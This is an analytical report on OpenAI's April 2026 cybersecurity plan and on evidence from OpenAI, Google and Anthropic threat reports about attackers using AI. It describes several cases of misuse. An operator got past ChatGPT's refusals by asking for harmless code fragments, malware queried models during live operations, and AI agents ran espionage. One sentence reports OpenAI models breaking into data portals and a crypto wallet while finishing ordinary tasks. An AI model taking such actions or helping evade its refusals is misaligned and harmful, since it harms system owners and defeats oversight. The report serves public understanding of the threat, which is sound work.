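# OpenAI's April 2026 warning that AI-driven attacks leave defenders less time to respond

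## What OpenAI said in April 2026, and the dispute it was answering

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI published a nine-page cybersecurity plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. It wrote that malicious actors already use AI to improve phishing, automate reconnaissance, write malware faster, evade detection and run their operations on a larger scale. OpenAI used this claim to argue that AI models with advanced cyber skills should be available to many vetted defenders, not only a few selected partners. Defenders are the people who keep computer systems secure, from a bank's security team to the volunteers who maintain free software.

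News coverage of the plan added that defenders have less and less time to respond. That claim is separate from the one about what attackers do with AI, and it needs different evidence. The case for broad access depends on both claims, and on the assumption that defenders who receive better models will gain more from them than attackers gain from the models they already have.

### The five uses, and the basic terms

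Phishing means sending messages that seem to come from someone the victim trusts, to get the victim to give away a password or open a harmful file. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines reconnaissance as gathering information for planning later operations, such as details of an organisation's staff and network. Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Evading detection means keeping security staff and their tools from noticing an intrusion. In *Stealth*, a MITRE catalogue entry for this kind of behaviour, the attacker blends in with legitimate activity and leaves the victim's defences running. A larger scale of operations means that the same group attacks more targets without hiring proportionally more people.

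The first four items are things an attacker does during an attack. The fifth is more of a result, and any of the others could lead to it. For example, a group that automates its reconnaissance can look at more organisations in a week.

Much of the argument about AI and security concerns flaws in software. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit (shortened from the entry *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute). An exploit is a working way to abuse a vulnerability. A patch is an update that removes the vulnerability, but only for those who install it.

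A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists, but people in the field use the word inconsistently. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor and the maker of the Claude models, applies "zero-day" to any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has attacked it. So when Anthropic reports that a model found thousands of zero-days, it is counting previously unknown flaws, not attacks.

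A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it or take it back. OpenAI also wrote of "mid-tier" systems without defining them; the word presumably covers capable models some way behind the frontier. This vague term is important to the plan because OpenAI wrote that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier systems. If that is right, keeping frontier models away from the public would still leave attackers able to do such harm.

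### Who wrote which part

In her signed foreword on the plan's second page, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's Head of National Security Policy, wrote that malicious actors use AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". The five-use claim is on the next page, in the unsigned body of the plan. Only scale appears in both statements. Baker's other two points are about who can attack and how well, while the five-use claim mostly lists tasks. Evidence that criminals use a chatbot to polish phishing messages would support that list without showing that their attacks have become more sophisticated.

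Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* printed the five-use claim as Baker's own words, along with the remark about mid-tier systems and several passages from later pages. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* more accurately attributed the claim to the document. Baker may have drafted or approved the whole plan, and introducing it does associate her with its contents, but the plan presents the claim as the company's.

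OpenAI announced the plan on a short web page that has the same title and lists the company as author. The page repeats the foreword's three points almost word for word but omits the five-use claim and Baker's name. Its publication date, 29 April, corrects the 30 April date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

Baker came to OpenAI from defence policy. According to Breaking Defense's *Sasha Baker acting undersecretary for policy to exit DoD in April* (2024), she became acting undersecretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's top policy post, in mid-2023 and was to leave at the end of April 2024. Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*, a profile by a University of Pennsylvania institute where she was later a visiting fellow, lists earlier posts at the National Security Council, with Senator Elizabeth Warren and with Defense Secretary Ashton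 Carter. She still held the OpenAI job in September 2026, when Capelouto (2026) reported on her views about China in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*. Her foreword seems to reflect her policy background, as it focuses on national risk, allies and institutions and includes little about how any particular attack works.

OpenAI's plan has five parts: wider access to defensive AI for vetted users, closer cooperation between governments and companies, better protection of the models against leaks and theft, continued oversight of how customers use them, and help for ordinary people to stay safe online.

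### What OpenAI said about time

Help Net Security wrote in its headline that time "is narrowing." OpenAI did not use that phrase in the plan, but it wrote about time in three places, with a different meaning in each.

"Attackers will not wait," Baker wrote in the foreword, arguing against holding back cyber-capable models. She argued that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools they can get, so delay harms only the defenders. On the next page, OpenAI described democratic societies' "temporary capability lead" over malicious actors and asked whether those societies can turn it into a lasting defensive advantage before the attackers catch up. The last page describes a "limited window of time" for institutions to get their response to AI right.

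All three are about how long governments, companies and AI developers have to prepare. A security team that has just found an intruder in its network is short of time in another sense, because it has only minutes, hours or days to respond. Either kind of time can change without the other. Attacks could become much faster while the leading laboratories stayed years ahead of any criminal group, or the laboratories could lose that lead without any change in how quickly a typical intrusion unfolds. "Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks" could mean either, and a reader who works in security will probably take it to mean the time to respond to an intrusion.

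OpenAI gave some reason for that reading. Faster malware development is one of the five uses, automated reconnaissance should also save attackers time, and Baker wrote that the threat environment "is accelerating". But the plan does not estimate how quickly defenders used to have to respond, how quickly they must respond now, or when the capability lead will end, and Help Net Security did not supply an estimate either. It is fair to say that OpenAI warned of attackers gaining speed and of a limited period in which to prepare, but not that it said AI had cut defenders' response time by a known amount.

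OpenAI also blamed older weaknesses that attackers could exploit before they had language models. In the same paragraph as the five-use claim, it listed systems that no longer receive support, uneven patching, insecure design, and flaws in open-source components that many other programs rely on.

### From February to the plan

The plan came out at the end of a busy three weeks in which OpenAI and Anthropic each gave outside defenders a model with unusual cyber skills. These are the main steps, with the companies' own dates where they published them:

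- On 5 February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) as a pilot, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). TAC gives vetted users more capable and more permissive models for defensive work, "permissive" meaning that the model refuses fewer requests. Refusals are a real nuisance for defenders, because a request to find the vulnerabilities in some code can come from its owner or from a burglar. OpenAI also predicted that many cyber-capable models, open-weight ones among them, would soon be widely available.
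- On 7 April Anthropic announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model went to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of zero-days, in its broad sense of the word, across every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The company did not plan a general release.
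- On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.4 model that it had trained to refuse less security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) it also said that it was expanding TAC to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.
- On 16 April OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up to support the effort, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Government AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate it.
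- On 21 April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Will Arm Critical Cyber Defenders With Frontier Model*, reports appeared that OpenAI had begun briefing state and federal officials on its cybersecurity product.
- On 29 April OpenAI published the plan and promised to open TAC to government defenders at every level.

SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* reported that US government agencies could not use GPT-5.4-Cyber at launch. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* recounted that OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said the Pentagon had accepted the limits Anthropic had originally asked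 for.

So OpenAI was offering security tools to a government that had just fallen out with OpenAI's main rival, and its plan was also a sales pitch. That is a good reason to check the five-use claim against people who had nothing to sell to that government, though it isn't evidence that the claim is wrong.

### What the two companies disagreed about

OpenAI did not name Anthropic in the plan. Baker described an approach that treats cyber-capable systems as too dangerous for broad defensive use and limits them to a very small number of approved partners, and she wrote that it "misses the central challenge". The reference was clear three weeks after Project Glasswing. Help Net Security named Anthropic in its first paragraph, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, had already called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos on the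 day the model appeared.

In outline, OpenAI argued that advanced cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available around the world, because techniques spread and open-source models improve. It said attackers are already using the models they have and do not need the best ones. Restricting frontier models to a few organisations would therefore do little to stop attackers, but it would deny most defenders (hospitals, water utilities, local governments) the best tools during the only period when those tools are better than the attackers'. OpenAI concluded that trusted defenders should get access quickly and in tiers, and that this access should be monitored and revocable. It called this approach "controlled acceleration".

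In that argument, the five-use claim is meant to show that attackers are already doing harm with ordinary models. If attackers were hardly using AI yet, or if only frontier models helped them much, there would be a stronger case for limiting access to frontier models while developers worked on safeguards, which is close to what Anthropic said it was doing.

In practice the two companies were closer in approach than the foreword suggests. OpenAI also rejected unrestricted release, and at first it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic said it aimed to let its users deploy models like Mythos at scale once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Five of the companies OpenAI named on 16 April (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch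 partners. TechInformed's description of Anthropic's programme as a more restrictive version of the same gated approach seems about right.

At a conference that month, shortly after the Glasswing announcement, Baker spoke about Spud, an OpenAI model then in development. Nextgov quoted her as wanting cyber defenders to have a chance to understand its capabilities, and perhaps use it to patch vulnerabilities, as it became widely accessible. Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, but the two companies differed over how many defenders should get one and how soon. Anthropic's was for some fifty organisations, while OpenAI's was for thousands of people and hundreds of teams, though most of those would receive something less permissive than GPT-5.4-Cyber.

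Even that difference shrank on 6 October 2026, when Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme that security teams can apply to. Anthropic said it would move the members of Project Glasswing into one of the tiers.

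## What evidence OpenAI gave for the claim

OpenAI gave no figure, example or source alongside the five-use claim on page 3 of the plan, or the remark about mid-tier systems that follows it. A nine-page policy document can't prove everything in it, and few people who work in security would deny that attackers use AI for at least some of the five purposes. But OpenAI was unusually well placed to give evidence, because by its own count more than 900 million people used its AI each week, and its investigators look for criminals and spies among them. In October 2025 those investigators published cases that fit the claim fairly well, but the plan links to a later report that fits it badly.

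### What the plan offers

In her foreword to OpenAI's plan, Baker cited "recent incidents" but named them only by type: disruption of critical infrastructure, large-scale ransomware, compromise of the software supply chain (tampering with a component that other programs include) and state-backed activity. She gave no victims, dates or places, and did not say that AI had played a part in any of the incidents. She presented them as evidence that the threat is accelerating, and wrote that AI "intensifies that reality".

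Baker also wrote that conversations with security experts in federal and state government and in large companies had informed the plan. The five-use claim may well come from those conversations, since these experts see attacks that OpenAI does not. However, OpenAI did not name the experts or report what they said.

OpenAI sounded less sure on page 5 than on page 3. It wrote that it wants to work with governments to "validate" two risks, one of which is that malicious actors are already using multiple models, accounts and platforms to scale their cyber activity. That is very close to the fifth of the five uses, which OpenAI had stated as fact on page 3. "Validate" is an odd word for something already established, but it may mean only that OpenAI wants officials to share its picture of the threat, since the item is about agreeing on one.

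The plan's main figure on security is on page 8, where OpenAI wrote that people send ChatGPT over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. With 900 million weekly users, that is roughly one such message a month for every 60 people. The figure measures people protecting themselves, and OpenAI used it to argue that ordinary users benefit from AI. It doesn't help in judging what attackers do, because some of the suspicious messages were presumably legitimate, scammers may have written the rest without AI, and OpenAI gave no earlier count to show a trend.

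The plan has two web links, neither of them on page 3. The one on page 8 leads to an OpenAI post about spotting scams. The other, on page 6 in a passage about how OpenAI protects its own models, leads to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a short OpenAI notice dated 25 February 2026. A reader following the plan's links to look for attackers using AI will end up at the full threat report linked from that notice. In reports of this kind, AI companies describe misuse they have found and accounts they have banned.

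### The February 2026 report

That report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes seven operations. Two were scams, and four were covert influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. The seventh was an approach to people in the United States that looked like the work of a foreign intelligence service. The table compares each operation with the five uses.

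| Operation | Who ran it, according to OpenAI | What they used ChatGPT for | Nearest of the five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Scam network, very likely in Cambodia | Ads, chatbot and messages for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men | Larger scale, if fraud counts |
| False Witness | Scam network, very likely in Cambodia | Fake law firms that charged fraud victims for "recovering" their money | Phishing, loosely: the aim was money, not passwords |
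| Silver Lining Playbook | Accounts likely in China | Emails offering paid consulting to US officials and analysts; questions about US persons and federal offices | Phishing and reconnaissance, in part |
| Trolling Stone | Users in several countries, mostly Russian-speaking | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Larger scale, if propaganda counts |
| No Bell | An account likely in Russia | Articles and posts on African politics, for publication under false identities | Larger scale, if propaganda counts |
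| Fish Food | Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Posts and batches of comments in several languages | Larger scale, if propaganda counts |
| "Cyber special operations" | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Editing progress reports on campaigns against dissidents and a Japanese politician | Larger scale, if propaganda counts |

OpenAI reported no malware development in any of the seven, and no use of ChatGPT to break into a network. The Chinese user's progress reports mentioned hacking into dissidents' livestreams among more than a hundred tactics, but OpenAI did not report that its model had helped with that.

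Silver Lining Playbook comes closest to the claim. The users drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, with subject lines meant to create urgency, and tried to move recipients quickly to a video call. The emails were deceptive, but the users were trying to recruit people, not to steal passwords or plant a harmful file. They also asked where federal offices were and what certain Voice of America presenters had discussed in interviews. This was reconnaissance of a sort, but ChatGPT answered from public sources and OpenAI described no automation. OpenAI called the exchanges technically unsophisticated, could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

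Whether the other six belong under "larger-scale operations" depends on what OpenAI meant by "cyber operations" in the plan. If it meant the term broadly, Date Bait is a good example. OpenAI thought this partly automated scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it based this on what the scammers typed and could not verify it. But OpenAI's October 2025 report used the heading "Cyber Operation" only for cases involving hacking tools, and put scams and influence campaigns under other headings. If OpenAI used the term the same way in April, none of the six is an example.

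Even if the claim is read broadly, producing more material does not necessarily have more effect. In the Fish Food case, one user had ChatGPT write seven short posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of an account's following probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

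The February report gives some support to a different part of the plan, the argument that attackers can manage without the best models. In October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly that campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned open-weight Chinese models that teams ran on their own machines. This case concerns propaganda, though, and the posts OpenAI could find had hardly any readers.

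### The October 2025 report

OpenAI would have done better to link its October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which contains three cases of people using ChatGPT for hacking.

The first group were malware developers. OpenAI traced several accounts to one Russian-speaking operator with apparent ties to criminal groups, after seeing evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The operator wanted help with a remote-access trojan (malware that lets an intruder control someone else's computer), tools for stealing passwords, and features that would hide the malware from security software. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for pieces of code that were harmless in themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk.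 OpenAI noticed that the operator kept returning to the same code, which looked like continuing development.

The second case involved a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, in which hackers sent deceptive emails to South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with North Korean hackers but did not attribute it to them. Each account seemed to be used for a separate task, such as working on browser extensions or private network connections. The users sought help with malware and with stealing saved passwords, and they drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaign Trellix described.

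The third group wrote in Chinese and behaved like hackers who gather intelligence for the Chinese state. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The users had ChatGPT write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, usually posing as a polite academic or conference organiser, and asked it to fix and extend their hacking tools. OpenAI considered them competent but unsophisticated. They worked carefully on the tone of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. In at least one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the address used to register a ChatGPT account, which ties the account to a real attack more firmly than any of the evidence about the other two groups.

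This third group's activity covers all five uses. The group mainly worked on phishing and malware development, and its users also asked for simple ways to disguise their code. They asked for help with ordinary scanning tools, which OpenAI classed as reconnaissance. They also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to collect email addresses from the web and write a suitable message to each person. That would have both automated reconnaissance and enlarged the operation, but OpenAI could not confirm that they ever used DeepSeek this way.

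OpenAI had already described similar cases in June 2025, in an earlier report also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. That report covered ten cases, some of them cyber threats. In one, according to TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report*, a Russian-speaking user wrote and refined Windows malware with ChatGPT's help.

In its October report, OpenAI found "no evidence of new tactics" and no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. The Chinese-language group mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", meaning fewer language errors and faster routine coding and troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote in its website announcement of the report that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

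Most of the five-use claim is compatible with this. An attacker can improve a phishing email or finish a piece of malware sooner without inventing anything. Baker's point about greater sophistication is harder to reconcile with it, because OpenAI's investigators had looked at three groups of hackers six months earlier and reported no such change. OpenAI had something to gain both times, since in October it was reassuring people about its products and in April it was arguing that defenders urgently needed them. The October finding deserves more weight because OpenAI supported it with cases.

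The October report is also the closest OpenAI came to giving evidence about speed, but that evidence is weak. OpenAI did not measure any time savings. The attackers hoped to save time on their own work, mostly writing emails and code before an attack began, which does not necessarily leave victims less time to respond to an intrusion.

### What OpenAI can see from its own accounts

The verbs in the five-use claim ("improve", "automate", "accelerate", "evade" and "increase") all imply that the attackers succeeded, but OpenAI sees people asking for help. For example, it could see that the Russian-speaking operator wanted code that would hide malware from security software, but not whether any security software missed the result. OpenAI wrote repeatedly in both the October and February reports that it could not confirm what users had done outside its platform.

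The purpose of a request is often unclear. OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, changing code or building a website, that could be innocent or malicious depending on who is asking. Its investigators try to tell the difference by looking at an account's behavior over time instead of judging single requests. They can also compare findings with security companies, which is how they linked two of the three October cases to known campaigns. The outside evidence makes the identification in those two cases more credible, but OpenAI still did not know how much ChatGPT had contributed to the attacks.

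OpenAI also cannot see how people use other companies' models. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer will not appear in its reports, and careful criminals have good reason to work that way. The reports therefore probably understate how much attackers use AI, and they may overrepresent careless attackers. This gap matters because the plan's argument depends on what attackers can do with models that no company monitors.

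OpenAI's reports don't show how common this misuse is. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts in about twenty months, counting scams, propaganda and hacking together. It did not say how many it had looked for, how many it had found and left out, or what share of attackers use AI at all. The change from three hacking cases in October to none in February therefore doesn't show a decline, since it could easily reflect what the investigators finished that winter and chose to write up. Anthropic has been more explicit about the selection in its threat reports. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

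In October, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. Even if that is right, it compares only the number of uses, and one successful scam can cost a victim thousands of dollars while one check takes a few seconds. OpenAI made no other comparison of frequency that month, so it gave none for phishing, malware or the other items in the five-use claim.

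Despite these limits, OpenAI had enough evidence to show that malicious actors are using AI for phishing or malware development, since a few well-described cases are sufficient for that. For reconnaissance and detection evasion, it had evidence of requests for help but not of how well the results worked. For larger operations, it had good material on fraud and propaganda, but its only evidence on hacking was a plan that the attackers may have dropped.

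### Test scores from December 2025

OpenAI also had evidence about what its models could do, but left it out of the plan. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, which OpenAI posted on 10 December 2025, gave the models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system, or solves a similar puzzle, to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

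That is a rise of 49 percentage points in three months. Part of it may come from comparing a general model with one that OpenAI had specialised for programming, so it is not a reliable measure of how fast the underlying technology improved. The exercises are also easier than real attacks in some ways, because the player knows there is a flaw to find and usually no security team is watching. Still, the score nearly tripled, and an increase that large matters whatever its exact cause.

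In the same post, OpenAI said it was preparing as though each new model could reach what it calls "High" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions that target companies or industrial plants and are meant to cause real-world effects. OpenAI was describing a level it expected models might reach, not one it had caught attackers using. It anticipated that misuse might be "viable from any frontier model in the industry".

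The October report's finding that ChatGPT gave attackers nothing new could have been out of date by April 2026, because the hackers it described had mostly been using models from before the jump in scores. Baker may have had this in mind when she wrote about sophistication. But a better model helps attackers only if they can get it to carry out their requests, and in the October cases ChatGPT had refused the openly malicious ones. OpenAI would have needed newer hacking cases to show that attackers had moved beyond small gains in efficiency, and the report linked in the plan contained none.

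### Threat reports since April 2026

OpenAI's later threat reports did not provide those cases. The first, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, described two sets of accounts that probably originated in China. One spread complaints that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Users in the first set asked for code to automate logging in to social media accounts and managing their interactions. They were using AI to enlarge an operation, but it was again a propaganda operation. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response.

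In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations and forge documents. They also used it for office work at the scam centre, such as keeping records of what workers owed. Some of those workers may have been victims of trafficking. OpenAI could not verify how much money the network had taken.

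The next two reports were about propaganda again. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank. Most of the articles OpenAI sampled from the think tank's website were copies of other people's work, and the operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising them. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russians had set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

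Three other publications add no new cases of intrusion by malicious actors. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) is a separate web page about the same Russian-speaking malware developers as the October 2025 report. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who manipulated OpenAI's own models into revealing their hidden reasoning, which others could use to build a competing model. Kovacs's *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (2026) describes break-ins that OpenAI's models carried out while working on ordinary tasks, with no malicious actor behind them.

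Hackers were still using AI, and may still have been using ChatGPT. Anthropic devoted about 37 pages of its September 2026 report to cyber operations in which people had used Claude.

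## How attackers were using AI, according to other investigators

Several companies other than OpenAI have described hackers using AI, including Anthropic in its September report. Google publishes such reports most regularly. Its threat analysts can see who misuses its Gemini models, and they also study malware from real attacks. Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates break-ins. These investigators often see inside victims' networks, which OpenAI mostly does not, so they can sometimes tell whether an attack worked. They also sell security products or, in Anthropic's case, models for defenders, so they have much the same reason as OpenAI to make the threat sound urgent.

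### Three meanings of "using AI"

When investigators write that hackers "used AI", they usually mean that a person asked a model for help and then carried out the attack in the ordinary way. OpenAI's own hacking cases followed this pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, described research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common use of AI, as it is for other users.

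It can also mean that malware calls a model while running on the victim's machine. The malware sends a prompt over the internet and runs the code or command the model returns.

In the most serious cases, an AI agent carries out most of the attack. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. A person usually still picks the target and may have to approve the important steps.

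AI help with an email or a script mostly saves the attacker some preparation. Malware that calls a model can behave differently from one machine to the next, but the model's provider can disable the account the malware depends on. An agent can work on many targets at once, which may let a small group do what used to take a large one.

OpenAI's five-use claim did not separate these meanings. "Automate" suggests an agent and "improve" suggests help, but a reader has to guess.

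### Phishing

State hackers were using models for phishing well before April 2026. The 12 February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives several examples. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies.

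In both cases a person was asking AI for help, and the main change was in language. People have long spotted phishing by its bad grammar and odd phrasing, and Google wrote that attackers can now largely remove those signs. Attackers also used models to keep up a believable conversation over several messages, so that victims would trust the sender before receiving a harmful file.

Email phishing fell to just 6% of intrusions in 2025, though, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations from that year. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim by phone, rose to 11%. That figure is a share of the cases in which Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

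If AI had made phishing emails much more effective, their share would probably have risen. Kutscher attributes the fall to better automated defences. That makes sense, because a filter can block a message based on where it came from or what it links to, however well written it is.

The 6% is still weak evidence that AI didn't help attackers. It is a share of intrusions, so it falls whenever another way of breaking in becomes more common. A further 10% of intrusions began with access that an earlier intruder had obtained, and some of that access may have come from phishing. Mandiant's clients are also organisations that needed outside investigators, and they may filter email better than a small firm or a town council does.

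Neither Kutscher nor Help Net Security attributed the rise in voice phishing to AI, although software can now imitate voices. The cases in the coverage involved human callers, such as members of a criminal group who impersonated employees and asked the help desk to reset their passwords. The suspected voice cloning that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May was in propaganda videos that impersonated journalists.

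None of this shows whether AI-written messages fool more people than messages criminals write unaided. Investigators mostly see the messages that worked, and they rarely know who or what wrote them. Finding out would require an experiment in which similar people receive both kinds of message, and even that would not account for the filters that stop many messages from arriving.

In the strongest phishing case, AI mattered less for writing the emails than for replacing much of the labour of running the campaign. Anthropic described the case in September 2026 and attributed it to a Russian espionage group whose activity was consistent with public reporting on the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard. AI agents researched and registered the group's web addresses, set up its servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them. People stepped in mainly to refine the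 agents' instructions. The group mainly abused a legitimate sign-in process for cloud email, and it took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Anthropic did not compare the campaign's success rate with that of the group's earlier, more manual campaigns.

### Reconnaissance

Investigators have better evidence on reconnaissance, because they can sometimes trace a model's output to an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that a group it could not attribute had used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. The group soon targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group compiled information on individuals in Pakistan. Google did not see it attack those people, but the group's campaign soon included similar targets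 in Pakistan.

By May the requests had become quite specific. Attackers asked models who reports to whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which helps them choose whom to approach and whom to impersonate. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a particular person's computer and asked for photographs of that person using it.

These are all people asking for help, and a patient person with a search engine might have done the same. OpenAI, though, claimed in its plan that attackers *automate* reconnaissance. The best public example in April 2026 was an espionage campaign from the previous autumn. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude catalogued hundreds of services and other entry points on the targets' systems, working on several targets at once.

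In May, Google described a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents to target a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. One agent kept a running record of its findings and used it to choose its next tool. In September, Anthropic described Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who were probably based in Changsha. Their agents searched continuously for exposed systems and added each round's findings to the next round's target list. Thirteen more agents collected public documents on a schedule, including US military and government material.

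Some malware also calls a model to do reconnaissance inside a machine that it has already infected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from November of that year, covers two examples that attackers had used in real operations:

- PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. It posed as an image generator and meanwhile asked Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, for commands that would gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.
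- QUIETVAULT, which stole the login tokens of software developers. It then checked whether the victim had AI tools installed, and if so used them to search the machine for more secrets.

PROMPTSTEAL had a new design, but AI does not seem to have added much to what it could do. Spyware routinely collects system details and copies documents, and a programmer could have written the commands into PROMPTSTEAL in advance. QUIETVAULT is perhaps more interesting, because it used the victim's own AI.

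### Malware and exploits

Help with code is the easiest of the five uses to establish. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week, largely to fix its programs, though Gemini refused the group's attempts to build anything that broke Google's rules. In a later study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists offensive tooling such as malware as the most common use, at 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560. Because Anthropic selected all 832 accounts for misuse, the percentage applies only to banned users and can't be used to estimate how many attackers use AI.

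Relying on a model can also expose attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that an Iranian group had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key. The exposed details helped Google disrupt the campaign.

Exploits are a harder test, because finding a new flaw and turning it into a working attack used to take rare skills. On 11 May 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's plan, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had been planning to use it on a large scale. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

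Google was highly confident that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, although it did not think the model was Gemini. Its published reasons are mostly about the code's style. The code was full of explanatory comments, had the tidy layout of a textbook example and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could find one by hand and then ask a model to write the program. Google's other reason is that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about trust that the developer had written into the software, a kind of error that language models are good at noticing and traditional scanning tools tend to miss.

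Google also doubted that the criminals had succeeded, writing that its own discovery may have prevented them from using the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) added that errors in how they implemented the exploit had probably hindered its use. The software's developer has since issued a patch.

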